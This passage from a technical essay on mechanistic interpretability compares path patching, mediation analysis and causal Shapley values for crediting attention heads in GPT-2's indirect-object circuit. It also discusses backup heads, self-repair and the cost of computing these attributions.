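The S-inhibition heads (S for subject) affect the output mainly through the name movers. They attend to the second "John" and change the name movers' queries so that the name movers attend less to "John" and more to "Mary". In the reduced model, removing all four S-inhibition heads lowered the logit difference to 0.24.

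Wang and colleagues also replaced the output of these heads with their output on altered sentences. Reversing the information about both which name was repeated and where it first appeared changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, a margin for the wrong name nearly as large as the original margin for the right one. Reversing only the position gave −0.99, and reversing only the name gave 1.77. The two effects are nearly additive, since the sum of a position term and a name term fits all six combinations they tried with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference.

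The duplicate-token and induction heads act one step earlier, detecting that "John" has occurred before. Changing the position information in their output caused a drop at least 88% as large as changing it in the S-inhibition heads did.

The circuit has 26 heads, including three less clear-cut duplicate-token and induction heads, and eight backup heads that matter mainly when the name movers are missing. It reproduces 87% of the full model's logit difference. If the circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more wrong answers. Adding a sentence that repeated "Mary" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the share was 0.4%.

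The circuit is still incomplete. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently. With some sets removed, the circuit's logit difference and the full model's were as much as 3.09 apart. The findings also come from one sentence pattern in a small model from 2019.

### Later uses

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium and found largely the same circuit. The one important difference was that the larger model's negative head, L19H1, attends to the repeated name and lowers its score, which helps the model. This head had the largest effect of any head on the logit difference.

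They then studied a task where the model must recall the colour of an object from a list. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 were the same as in the indirect-object circuit. Two heads, L15H14 and L16H15, contributed 28% and 13% of the logit difference directly, while L19H1 contributed only about 1%. A head's direct effect therefore depends on the task as well as on the model.

Path patching requires a lot of computation, which has limited its use on larger models. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) first discards heads that seem irrelevant to the task and then applies path patching to the rest. This reduced the computation by 60% to 93% in tests on GPT-2 and on Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters. The study uses noising and covers only attention heads.

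Researchers have also applied the method outside language. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measures direct effects in a transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced by high-energy collisions. It scales the effects by the gap between the clean and corrupted logit differences. These averaged 0.021 and 0.089, so a reported direct effect of 0.71 corresponds to a change of only about 0.05 in the logit difference (own calculation).

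Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, presented at the BlackboxNLP workshop, point out that earlier methods usually measure sets of paths that share a connection. If A sends a signal to B, and B affects the output both directly and through a third head, ordinary path patching scores both continuations together. Their method isolates a single path from the input to the output:

1. Change the signal that the first component on the path sends to the second.
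2. Recompute the second component and calculate how much its output changes.
3. Pass only this change on to the next component on the path, leaving all other signals as they were.
4. Continue to the final residual stream and measure the change in the logits.

GPT-2 small has about 23 trillion such paths, even if we ignore MLPs and token positions, because a path can pass through any one of 12 heads or none in each of 12 layers (13¹², own calculation). Brunello and colleagues therefore build paths backwards from the output and extend only those whose score exceeds a threshold. This assumes that no complete path has a larger effect than the part already built. The assumption can fail when two continuations have large effects that cancel out, because their shared part then scores close to zero (own calculation).

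On the indirect-object task, the method recovered 97.5% of the components in the 2022 circuit but only 47.6% of its connections. In a public benchmark, it scored 2.24 for GPT-2 small, close to the best listed method's 2.30. For Qwen2.5 on the same task, it scored 0.35, hardly better than a random circuit's 0.28. Brunello and colleagues suggest that the search found too few connections for a model with more layers.

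Two circuits can have few connections in common and both be correct. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used an automated method that tests individual connections to extract 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models. Circuits from the same model often had different connections but performed the same computation, and repeated searches on similar inputs also gave different circuits.

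### Path-patching scores need not add up

In the running example, neither noising nor denoising gives direct and indirect scores that add up to 7. Scores also fail to add up in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' induction experiment, which used a trained model. Their first hypothesis combined three claims, one each for the queries, keys and values of the induction heads. Tested separately, the claims left 51.3%, 46.7% and 35.9% of the effect unexplained, or 133.9% in total, but tested together they left only 71.8% (own calculation). Interactions may account for part of this gap, but the score also leaves out the sign of each change, so changes in opposite directions can cancel when the claims are combined.

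Scores along a chain count the same effect more than once, even without interactions. In the indirect-object circuit, information about the repeated name passes from the duplicate-token heads to the S-inhibition heads and then to the name movers. Corrupting it at any stage lowers the same logit difference. If a chain of k components passes along a signal that adds 1 unit to the output, noising any one of its k connections removes the whole unit, so the scores add up to k (own calculation).

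The direct effects do add up if the researcher freezes the MLPs and the final normalisation as well as the heads, because the residual stream is a sum. In the running example, the direct effects are then 1 for A, 4 for B and 2 for the MLP, a total of 7 (own calculation). But this method credits A with only 1 unit, although B and the MLP are active only because A is. It would likewise give the S-inhibition heads almost no credit for what they do through the name movers.

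## Applying causal Shapley values to attention heads

A causal Shapley value can credit an attention head for its effects through later heads, and the heads' values still sum to the total effect being divided. Heskes and colleagues defined these values for the input features of a prediction model, but the definition needs only a causal graph and a way to intervene on it. A transformer has both, so its attention heads can be the players.

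### From features to heads

For one pair of prompts, the value of a coalition S of heads comes from a single run (own calculation):

1. Run the corrupted prompt.
2. Overwrite the output of each head in S with its output from the clean run.
3. Let all other heads, the MLPs and the normalisation steps recompute.
4. Record the logit difference as v(S).

If S is empty, v(S) is the output of the ordinary corrupted run. If S contains one head, v(S) is the result of denoising that head. With tabular features, v(S) is an average, because a winter day can have many temperatures. Here each absent head has only one value, so a single run gives v(S) exactly. The researcher can average the shares over many pairs of prompts, which by linearity gives the shares of the average logit difference.

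Splitting a share into direct and indirect parts takes one more run each time a head i joins a coalition S. The researcher starts from the run that gave v(S), freezes every other head at the value it had there, inserts the clean output of head i, and lets the MLPs recompute. This is a path patch from head i to the final residual stream, except that the heads in S are already clean. Let D(S) be the change in output that this patch produces, and T(S) the change when the later heads outside S respond as well. Then (own calculation)

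direct part of φ(i) = weighted average of D(S) over all coalitions S without i,

indirect part of φ(i) = weighted average of T(S) − D(S) over the same coalitions,

with the usual Shapley weights. In other words, the indirect part compares activation patching with path patching for the same head in the same context.

Ordinary denoising path patching measures D(S) only for the empty coalition. In the running example, y = A + 4B + 2AB, it gives head A a direct effect of 1. The same patch gives 3 when B is already clean, and A's direct part is 2, the average of 1 and 3. With 144 heads, a given head comes first in 1 of every 144 orderings, so the ordinary path-patching score gets less than 1% of the weight in the direct part (own calculation).

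### Three games with the same heads

The result depends on what happens to the heads outside the coalition and on whether the heads inside it have fixed values. Three combinations of these choices are easy to confuse, and they give different shares in the running example. In all three, v is 0 for no heads and 7 for both (own calculation).

| Game | Absent heads | Present heads | v(A) | v(B) | A's share | B's share |
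|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute | Recompute on the corrupted prompt | Fixed at clean values | 7 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Frozen | Fixed at corrupted values | Fixed at clean values | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Knockout | Fixed at corrupted values | Recompute on the clean prompt | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

The recompute game is the direct translation of causal Shapley values to attention heads. It measures how much of the clean answer returns when a researcher restores a head's clean signal, including the signal's downstream effects. It is useful for deciding where to intervene.

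In the frozen game, an absent head can't respond to anything, as with marginal Shapley values. The shares measure how much the output depends on what each head writes, whatever caused the head to write it. This is suitable for studying how the last steps of the model combine the heads' signals.

The knockout game measures what each head adds as a working part of the model. B alone is worth nothing here because A is disabled and B has nothing to copy, whereas B alone is worth 4 in the recompute game because the researcher sets B's output by hand. The knockout shares equal the counterfactual Shapley values of Lee and colleagues, which also come from removing clean values from the clean run. The knockout game is closest to how researchers test circuits, and it suits someone who wants to know which heads the model needs.

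Published measurements are enough to work out a small knockout game for GPT-2 small. Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of groups of heads with their outputs on prompts with three unrelated names. Replacing the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, replacing the other 118 lowered it by 1.44, and replacing all 144 lowered it by 3.68. Treating the two groups as two players gives (own calculation):

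| Order of arrival | Circuit adds | Other heads add |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit, then others | 2.24 | 1.44 |
| Others, then circuit | 4.75 | −1.07 |
| Average | 3.50 | 0.19 |

The circuit receives about 95% of the credit. The other heads help when the circuit is working and do harm when it isn't, and their small share is the average of these two larger, opposite effects.

### The methods side by side

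The next table shows the results for the running example from mediation analysis, path patching and the three games (own calculation). For path patching, the column for B shows B's direct effect on the output.

| Measure | A, direct | A, indirect | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation, pure direct + total indirect | 1 | 6 | – | 7 |
| Mediation, total direct + pure indirect | 3 | 4 | – | 7 |
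| Path patching, denoising | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Path patching, noising | 3 | 6 | 6 | 15 |
| Shapley, recompute game, A first | 1 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| Shapley, recompute game, both orders | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Shapley, frozen game | 2 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Shapley, knockout game | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

The two mediation rows divide the whole effect of A between its routes, and neither gives B any credit of its own.

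The path-patching rows count the route through B twice. For example, denoising assigns 4 units to A for activating B and the same 4 units to B for its output.

When A comes first in the order, the recompute game matches the first mediation row. Including the other order moves 3 units out of A's indirect part, 2 to B and 1 to A's direct part.

The frozen game has no indirect part. Each head's share is the average of its direct effects under denoising and noising, which are 1 and 3 for A and 4 and 6 for B. With more than two heads, the average also includes direct effects measured with some of the other heads clean and the rest corrupted.

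We can extend the split to the knockout game by letting A's own signal return before B responds. A's signal adds 1 in both orders. B's response then adds 6 if B is working and nothing if B is disabled, so A's indirect part is the average, 3.

A's share therefore ranges from 2 to 7 across the Shapley rows, even though the model, prompts and averaging formula stay the same. A head's Shapley value is hard to interpret unless the researcher also states which game it comes from and which orders it includes.

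### What the shares add up to

If only heads are players, their Shapley values add up to v(all heads) minus v(no heads). Here v(no heads) is the corrupted output, but v(all heads) may differ from the clean output because the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the words before the first layer, still come from the corrupted prompt.

For many tasks this makes no difference. Only heads move information between positions, and the model predicts the next word from the last position. Both versions of the sentence about the store end in "to", so if every head has its clean output, the residual stream at "to" and the prediction are the same as in the clean run (own calculation).

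When the clean and corrupted prompts end in different words, the heads' Shapley values don't add up to the full difference between the two outputs. Suppose the clean prompt is "The key", the corrupted one is "The keys", and the output measures the preference for "is" over "are". The last word can affect this preference through the MLPs alone. If that route contributes 3 units and the heads contribute 7, the outputs differ by 10 but the heads' values add up to only 7 (own calculation). Including the token embeddings as an extra player would account for the missing 3 units.

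Leaving some heads out of the game also changes the sum of the shares. In the knockouts by Vaidvanathan and colleagues, the shares for all 144 heads would add up to 3.68. If only the 26 circuit heads were players and the other heads kept running, the shares would add up to 4.75 (own calculation), so percentages from the two games would have different denominators.

### Heads that arrive after their causes

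In the recompute game, a head can already have its clean value before it is added, so its marginal contribution is zero. This happens to B when it is added after A. How often it happens in a real model depends on the corrupted prompt, as the name movers illustrate (own calculation).

Suppose the corrupted prompt changes only the second "John" to "Mary". The first half of the sentence stays the same, so a name mover can still read "Mary" there. Once the S-inhibition heads have their clean values, the name mover attends to the right name and produces nearly its clean output. Adding the name mover to the coalition then changes little, so the S-inhibition heads receive part of its credit.

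With three unrelated names, the corrupted prompt doesn't contain "Mary". The S-inhibition heads can direct the name mover to the right position, but the name mover then copies another name. Only inserting the name mover's own clean output brings back "Mary", so the name movers should receive most of the credit and the S-inhibition heads very little. Consistent with this, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that denoising a single S-inhibition head with these prompts changed the logit difference by between −0.02 and +0.25, compared with +2.58 for the name mover L9H9.

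Causal Shapley values therefore don't guarantee that heads early in a circuit receive credit for their indirect effects. A researcher who wants to credit the S-inhibition heads should use swapped names or the knockout game, in which a name mover works properly only if the heads before it do.

### The cost for 144 heads

Calculating Shapley values exactly from the definition requires the value of every coalition. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 2¹⁴⁴ coalitions, or about 2 × 10⁴³ (own calculation). *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which proposes a learned alternative, notes that patching n components one at a time takes n runs, while a complete account of their interactions takes 2ⁿ.

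Researchers can instead sample random orders and average the contributions. For one pair of prompts, the costs are (own calculation):

| Method | Patched runs |
|---|---|
| Direct effects by path patching, all heads | 144 |
| Shapley values, one sampled order | 144 |
| Shapley values with the direct and indirect split, one sampled order | 288 |

One sampled order therefore takes about as much compute as a full set of path-patching scores, but one order isn't enough for a reliable average. With 1,000 orders for each of 200 pairs of prompts, the split would take 57.6 million runs, compared with 28,800 for path patching.

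A design that draws a new order for each pair of prompts needs far fewer runs. The 200 pairs take 57,600 runs, twice as many as path patching, and the average still has the right expected value. Its standard error is about 7% of the spread in a head's contributions across orders and prompts. If that spread were 1 unit of logit difference, the error would be 0.07. The average head's share is only about 0.03 (3.68/144), so this design could identify the main heads but not rank the minor ones. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take 10,000 pairs and 2.9 million runs (own calculation).

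The frozen game takes less compute because the researcher has already recorded every head's output. Each run only adds up the chosen outputs and recomputes the MLPs and normalisation steps at the last position (own calculation).

Sampling estimates averages well but can miss rare combinations. The 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit form about 67 million subsets. When Wang and colleagues tested whether the circuit was complete, removing random subsets or whole groups of heads showed only small differences between the circuit and the full model. Only a greedy search, which built up a subset one head at a time, found subsets that showed the circuit was incomplete. A Shapley value estimated from random orders could be accurate without revealing that such a subset exists.

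### Why the exact algorithm doesn't help

Witter and colleagues found a way to compute do-Shapley values exactly without testing every coalition. It works because some interventions are redundant. If season affects bike rentals only through temperature, setting season and temperature has the same effect as setting temperature alone.

They call a coalition irreducible if every member has a route to the outcome that avoids the other members. Any other coalition has the same value as a smaller, irreducible one. Their algorithm finds all the irreducible coalitions from the graph, evaluates each once, and gives it the combined weight of all the coalitions that share its value. The running time is proportional to the number of irreducible coalitions, which can range from n, the number of players, to 2ⁿ. In 156 tabular datasets with causal graphs learned from the data, the number was often far below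 2ⁿ.

A transformer is the worst case for the algorithm because every head adds its output to the residual stream and so has a direct arrow to the output that no other head can block. Every coalition is therefore irreducible, and the algorithm would have to evaluate all 2¹⁴⁴ coalitions (own calculation). In the running example, A alone and A with B both have the value 7, but only because B copies A exactly. The algorithm uses only the graph, where A and B each have their own arrow to the output, so it would still evaluate both coalitions.

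Removing the direct arrows would hardly help. If each layer of a transformer had 12 heads that sent signals only to the next layer, and only the last layer reached the output, a later layer would block an earlier head only when all 12 of the later layer's heads were in the coalition, which is rare. About 99.7% of all coalitions would still be irreducible (own calculation). The algorithm suits graphs with bottlenecks, but a transformer has many heads working in parallel.

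### Shapley values inside transformers

No published study appears to split an attention head's Shapley value into direct and indirect parts, although a search of such a large literature can miss one. Researchers have used Shapley values inside transformers in other ways.

Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, divide a single head's credit among its query, key and value. They first pass the two possible answers, such as "Mary" and "Bob", through the model separately and take the difference between the resulting vectors in the last layer. A head scores highly if the change in its output between the corrupted and clean prompts points in this direction. To value a coalition, they compute the head's output with clean inputs for the channels in the coalition and corrupted inputs for the others. Three channels form only eight coalitions, so the calculation is exact. The query's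 share, for example, is

φ(Q) = ⅓[v(Q) − v(none)] + ⅙[v(QK) − v(K)] + ⅙[v(QV) − v(V)] + ⅓[v(QKV) − v(KV)].

A head computes its query, key and value in parallel, so changing one of these channels doesn't affect the others. The recompute, frozen and knockout games therefore give the same shares, and there is no indirect part (own calculation). The method is still useful because the channels' effects interact, so noising or denoising them one at a time can give scores that don't sum to the total effect, as in the AND circuit.

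On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, Saurez and colleagues found that the query received most of the credit in name movers, while the key received most in S-inhibition heads. The first result agrees with Wang and colleagues' path patching, which showed that the S-inhibition heads act on the name movers' queries. The second agrees less well, because Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads depended mainly on their values. Wang and colleagues measured the final logit difference, which includes the effect through the name movers, whereas Saurez and colleagues measured what a head itself writes in the direction of the answer, which leaves out most of what an S-inhibition head does.

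Other studies keep the Shapley formula but change the value function so that the shares no longer describe effects on the output. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses heads as players and values a coalition by the entropy of its attention patterns, which measures how much they vary between inputs. It computes each head's share by adding the head's own value to half of each of its pairwise interactions, then removes the heads with the lowest shares. This shortcut is exact for two players but omits interactions among three or more. A head whose attention varied widely would score highly even if later layers did not use its output (own calculation).

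Tokens can also be the players. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes a version in which the model's prediction is the value and a mask replaces each absent token. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) treats attention weights as capacities in a flow network and proves that the maximum flow is a Shapley value in models that read only earlier tokens, but it calls this correspondence trivial. Both methods assign credit to tokens in the prompt, so neither shows which heads produced the answer.

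The closest existing work to a Shapley analysis of heads is an experiment by Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*. They chose ten heads from the indirect-object circuit and measured the logit difference for all 1,024 combinations of working and disabled heads, replacing the output of each disabled head with its average. This is the knockout game with ten players. They reported each head's smallest and largest contributions and the one it makes on its own, rather than an average of its contributions. Depending on which other heads were working, the contribution ranged from 0.32 to 1.82 for the S-inhibition head L8H6 and from −1.21 to 0.19 for the name mover L9H6.

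Finding these extremes requires testing every combination, because a sample can miss them. Aghilar and colleagues argue that a single score can't show whether a head's contribution is unique, duplicates that of other heads, or depends on them. Their measurements are also enough to compute Shapley values for the ten heads, but splitting those values into direct and indirect parts would require more runs with the later heads frozen.

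## Backup heads and interactions: where the methods give different answers

A head's contribution can depend on the other heads because of self-repair, in which later components make up for the removal of an earlier one. A small model shows how this affects each method (own calculation). Let

y = 3A + 2B,

where head A comes first and head B is a backup that switches on only when A is missing. In the intact model, A is 1, B is 0 and the output is 3. If a researcher removes A, B becomes 1 and the output is 2. Removing A costs only 1 unit, although A contributed 3 units directly, because B returns 2 of them.

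The causal Shapley value divides the change from 2, the output without A, to 3. B's clean value is 0, so adding B to the coalition means switching it off:

| Order of arrival | A, direct | A, indirect | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| B, then A | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| Average | 3 | −1 | −1 |

Removing B from the intact model changes nothing, and removing it after A lowers the output by 2 units, but a researcher who saw only the averages would conclude that B harms the answer and that the model would do better without it. The asymmetric version uses only the first row. It correctly shows that A contributes 3 units and keeps something worth 2 units switched off, but B's share of 0 makes B look irrelevant. Path patching also gives A a direct effect of 3 and an indirect effect of −2. Noising and denoising agree here because the effects of A and B on the output add up.

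The knockout game gives B a positive share. Suppose a disabled head outputs 0 and a working head responds normally. The output is then 0 with neither head working, 3 with only A, 2 with only B and 3 with both, so A receives 2 units and B receives 1 (own calculation). B's share is negative in the recompute game because that game measures the effect of switching B off, while the knockout game measures the effect of having a working backup. The knockout game is therefore better for finding backups.

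### Evidence for self-repair

In 2022, Wang and colleagues found eight backup name movers in GPT-2 small, heads that take over when researchers disable the name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recount in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that Wang's team chose the heads whose direct effect exceeded a 2% threshold after this knockout, and that only four of the eight behave much like name movers.

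In 2023, *The Hydra Effect* tested for self-repair in a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a named person plays. For each layer, the paper compared the direct effect on the logit of the model's preferred answer with the total effect. The total effect is the change in that logit after replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts and letting later layers respond.

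"The Hydra Effect" reports that, for most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the direct effect. This was unexpected, since removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it, making the total effect at least as large as the direct one. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more.

Late MLPs also compensated. They normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, but they lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the answer was removed. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, they explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' changes.

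In the causal Shapley split from the previous section, a response by the MLPs would lower a head's direct part, while a response by later heads would lower its indirect part (own calculation). The MLPs' response affects the direct part because the MLPs recompute when the researcher measures it.

Wang and colleagues suggested that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Chinchilla self-repairs even though it was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary. *The Hydra Effect* offers only the conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks components and so favors models that can work without them.

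Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, remeasured the repair in GPT-2 small. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether the backups caused the repair, they removed the name movers and froze the backups at their normal outputs, which lowered the logit difference by another 0.57. Freezing the backups removed their extra contribution of 1.11, about twice that drop, so something else must have offset part of the loss (own calculation).

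### Finding a backup by removing the head it replaces

A backup that does nothing in the intact model looks the same as an irrelevant head. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on a head's activation, gradient and individual removal in the intact model can always tell them apart. Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore measures each head twice:

score(u) = size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect with S present.

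Here u is the candidate head and S is a set of heads that the researcher already knows are important. The size of an effect is the variance of the changes in the logits, with each token weighted by its original probability. In the two-head example, removing B changes the output by 0 when A is present and by 2 when A is missing, so B is easy to identify.

With the three name movers as S, the method ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. The gain depended on removing the name movers. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than chance.

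The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. In twelve tests covering four types of head, the researchers compared the scores with the repair each head carried. The correlation was positive in eleven tests but averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the heads chosen by the method completed a circuit better than adding random heads. In three of those models, however, adding the next-strongest induction heads did better still.

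Conditional co-ablation also weights interactions differently from a Shapley value. Removing S changes a head's effect by the sum of all its interactions with members of S, including those among more than two heads. A Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the heads involved. In the two-head example, the interaction is 2 units, so removing A increases B's effect by 2, but B's knockout share is 1 (own calculation).

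The difference grows with the number of heads a backup replaces. Suppose a backup adds 2 units only when all three name movers are missing. In the knockout game, it contributes only if it is added before all three, which happens in a quarter of the orders, so its share is 0.5 (own calculation). Conditional co-ablation would measure the full 2 units, but only if the researcher already knew which three heads to remove.

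### What patching measures when there are many mediators

Vaidyanathan and colleagues analysed the mediated interaction, the amount by which a head's noising score differs from its denoising score. For a head M, let a be the clean prompt and a′ the corrupted one. The interaction is

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′),

where Y(a′, M(a)), for example, is the output on the corrupted prompt with M at its clean value. It measures how much M's effect depends on the rest of the model. A transformer almost always leaves room for such an interaction, because the residual stream and the other heads carry information around any one head, and later non-linear components then combine it with that head's output.

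The interaction depends on how much the head's output changes between the two prompts, how much everything else changes, and how nonlinear the later layers are. It is zero if the later layers are linear. Similar prompts give similar rankings because the changes between them are small. On a grammar task where the prompts differ by one word, noising and denoising ranked the heads in GPT-2 small almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. On a task that requires a later year to complete a date range, the correlation was 0.513 in GPT-2 small and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL.

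Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 small benchmark transformers that a compiler had built from known programs. In 99 of them, every interaction was practically zero. A method that ignores interactions could therefore do well on such a benchmark and still fail on a trained language model.

Their main experiment used 1,000 pairs of indirect-object prompts, with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt. The ranks below are among all 144 heads in GPT-2 small:

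| Head | Group | Denoising (rank) | Noising (rank) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) | −1.56 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.48 (4) | 0.11 (20) | −0.37 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) | +1.24 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) | +1.06 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 (144) | −1.25 (144) | +0.37 |

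Noising makes the name movers look weak because the rest of the model compensates when they are corrupted. By this measure, corrupting L9H6 even improves the answer. Denoising misses L8H6 and L5H5 because a corrupted prompt with three different names has no repeated name for them to act on. The top 26 heads under noising include all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads, but the top 26 under denoising include only one of these nine, L5H5.

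The scores also vary a lot between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising score was larger than its average.

### Interactions between heads

When a researcher noises several heads together, the joint effect is

joint effect = sum of the individual noising effects + sum of the cross-interactions,

with one cross-interaction for every group of two or more heads. For two heads, it is positive if each matters more once the other is gone, as with a backup, and negative if each matters less, as along a chain. The Shapley value in the knockout game is the individual noising effect plus an equal share of each cross-interaction the head takes part in (own calculation):

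| Example | Removing A alone | Removing B alone | Removing both | Cross-interaction | Shares of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup: y = 3A + 2B | 1 | 0 | 3 | +2 | 2 and 1 |
| Chain: y = A + 4B + 2AB | 7 | 6 | 7 | −6 | 4 and 3 |

In the indirect-object circuit, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and an earlier head that detects the repeated name. Every cross-interaction was negative, as expected along a chain.

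A less expected result was that three of the four backup heads that behave like name movers, including L10H10, had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were working. Their high denoising ranks therefore show that they can help produce the name, but not that they respond when the name movers fail. Other backup heads did respond, with L10H2's effect rising from 0.05 to 0.31 and L11H2 changing from harming the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

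The changes in the eight backup heads add up to 1.06, and L11H2 accounts for more than half of this (own calculation). Gong and colleagues found a similar growth of 1.11, although they measured direct contributions to the logits. The negative name mover L10H7 changed even more, from −1.25 to +0.27. This fits McDougall and colleagues' account of copy suppression, since L10H7 has much less to suppress when the name movers stop predicting the name. Some of the apparent repair therefore comes from a head suppressing the name less, rather than from a backup head taking over.

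### Averaging over sets and pinning later heads

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) propose a score that accounts for interactions in two ways. They patch sets of heads together, so that a head and its backup sometimes fail at the same time. They also pin some later heads at their pre-patch values, so that those heads can't compensate. The pinned heads are witnesses in the sense that Urbaniak and colleagues used in the example of Alice's loan. The full score averages over many choices of patched and pinned heads.

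In the indirect-object circuit, including witnesses reversed the ranking of two groups of heads. With ordinary noising, the backup name movers scored 0.74 and the name movers 0.14. With witnesses, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60, an order that matches their roles in the intact model.

The averaging over sets is closely related to a Shapley value. In one version, the researchers compare, for each set size, the average effect of patching sets that contain a head with the average effect of patching sets that don't, and then average the differences over sizes. If they used every size from 1 to n − 1 and enough samples, the result for head i would satisfy

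φ(i) = total / n + [(n − 1) / n] × score(i),

where n is the number of heads, total is the effect of patching all of them, and φ(i) is the Shapley value for the same patches (own calculation). Both measures would therefore rank the heads identically. The scores add up to zero instead of the total, however, so they can't serve as shares of credit. A head with no effect gets a negative score if the total is positive.

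Pinning works like the freezing step in path patching. If a researcher patches one head and pins every later head at its clean value, the result is the head's direct effect from noising, including any paths through MLPs (own calculation). Pinning B in the backup example increases the effect of removing A from 1 to 3. But pinning also blocks useful indirect effects. In the chain example, it lowers A's score from 7 to 3, and it would remove most of the effect of the S-inhibition heads, which act through the name movers. Pinning only some of the later heads is a compromise between letting backup heads compensate and blocking indirect effects.

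Sampling sets for every head takes too much computation in large models, so the main experiments used a trained version of the method called JuntaLearner. It learns which sets have large effects, starting with large sets and moving to smaller ones. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues tested it on five tasks in each of three models, using three measures:

- Faithfulness is how much of the model's performance remains when only the circuit works normally.
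- Kill is how much performance falls when the researcher patches the circuit.
- Net is the damage to the target task minus the average damage to other tasks.

With one configuration per model, JuntaLearner averaged 0.65 on kill, 0.59 on faithfulness and 0.48 on net, compared with 0.64, 0.59 and 0.47 for noising one head at a time. Choosing the best configuration for each task and measure raised its scores to 0.67, 0.61 and 0.54, but this probably overstates the gain because the choice was based on those same scores. On Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model, training took 14 to 16 minutes, while noising every head took 97.

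Pinning all eligible later heads lowered all three measures in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B, it improved net but lowered kill and faithfulness. All three default configurations leave the later heads free. Pinning may have lowered the measures because the tests let backups respond, so a head that matters only when its backups are blocked receives little credit. The loss of indirect effects could also contribute, but the experiments don't separate these explanations.

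### Redundant causes and broken chains

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that the problem comes from the test these methods share. Researchers usually count a component as a cause if changing it changes the output, but this test can fail in two ways.

Removing one cause at a time can miss redundant causes, as noising does in an OR circuit. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both hit it at the same moment, removing either throw changes nothing, so neither seems to be a cause. A backup head is a different case, called preemption, as when Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle only if hers had missed.

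Dependence also doesn't always carry over along a chain. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. Survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would have been safe without it. Mueller notes that dependence does carry over if every path runs through the middle step and the first step can produce every value of it. Individual heads rarely meet this condition, since the residual stream bypasses them.

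A search that keeps only components with an effect on the final output can therefore miss the components that produce an intermediate step. Mueller illustrates this with a circuit that continues numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a small language model. The published circuit included a component in layer 3 that promotes the next item, but no components that explained its input. When Mueller measured effects on that component instead of the final output, he found earlier components that detect numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences.

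Averaging over coalitions solves only part of the problem. The next table shows the results for these cases (own calculation). Output is 3 units in each of the two redundant cases, and the hiker's survival counts as 1. "Removal" is the loss from removing each cause alone.

| Case | Causes | Removal | Knockout shares | Recompute shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous causes | A and B | 0 and 0 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
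| Perfect backup | A and backup B | 0 and 0 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1.5 and −1.5 |
| Hiker | Boulder and ducking | 0 and 1 | −0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |

The knockout game finds both redundant causes, while removing them one at a time misses them. But its shares are the same whether B was active all along or only a backup, so you can't tell from them which head produced the answer. Path patching can distinguish the two cases, because noising gives A a direct effect of 3 when B is a backup and 0 when both heads are active.

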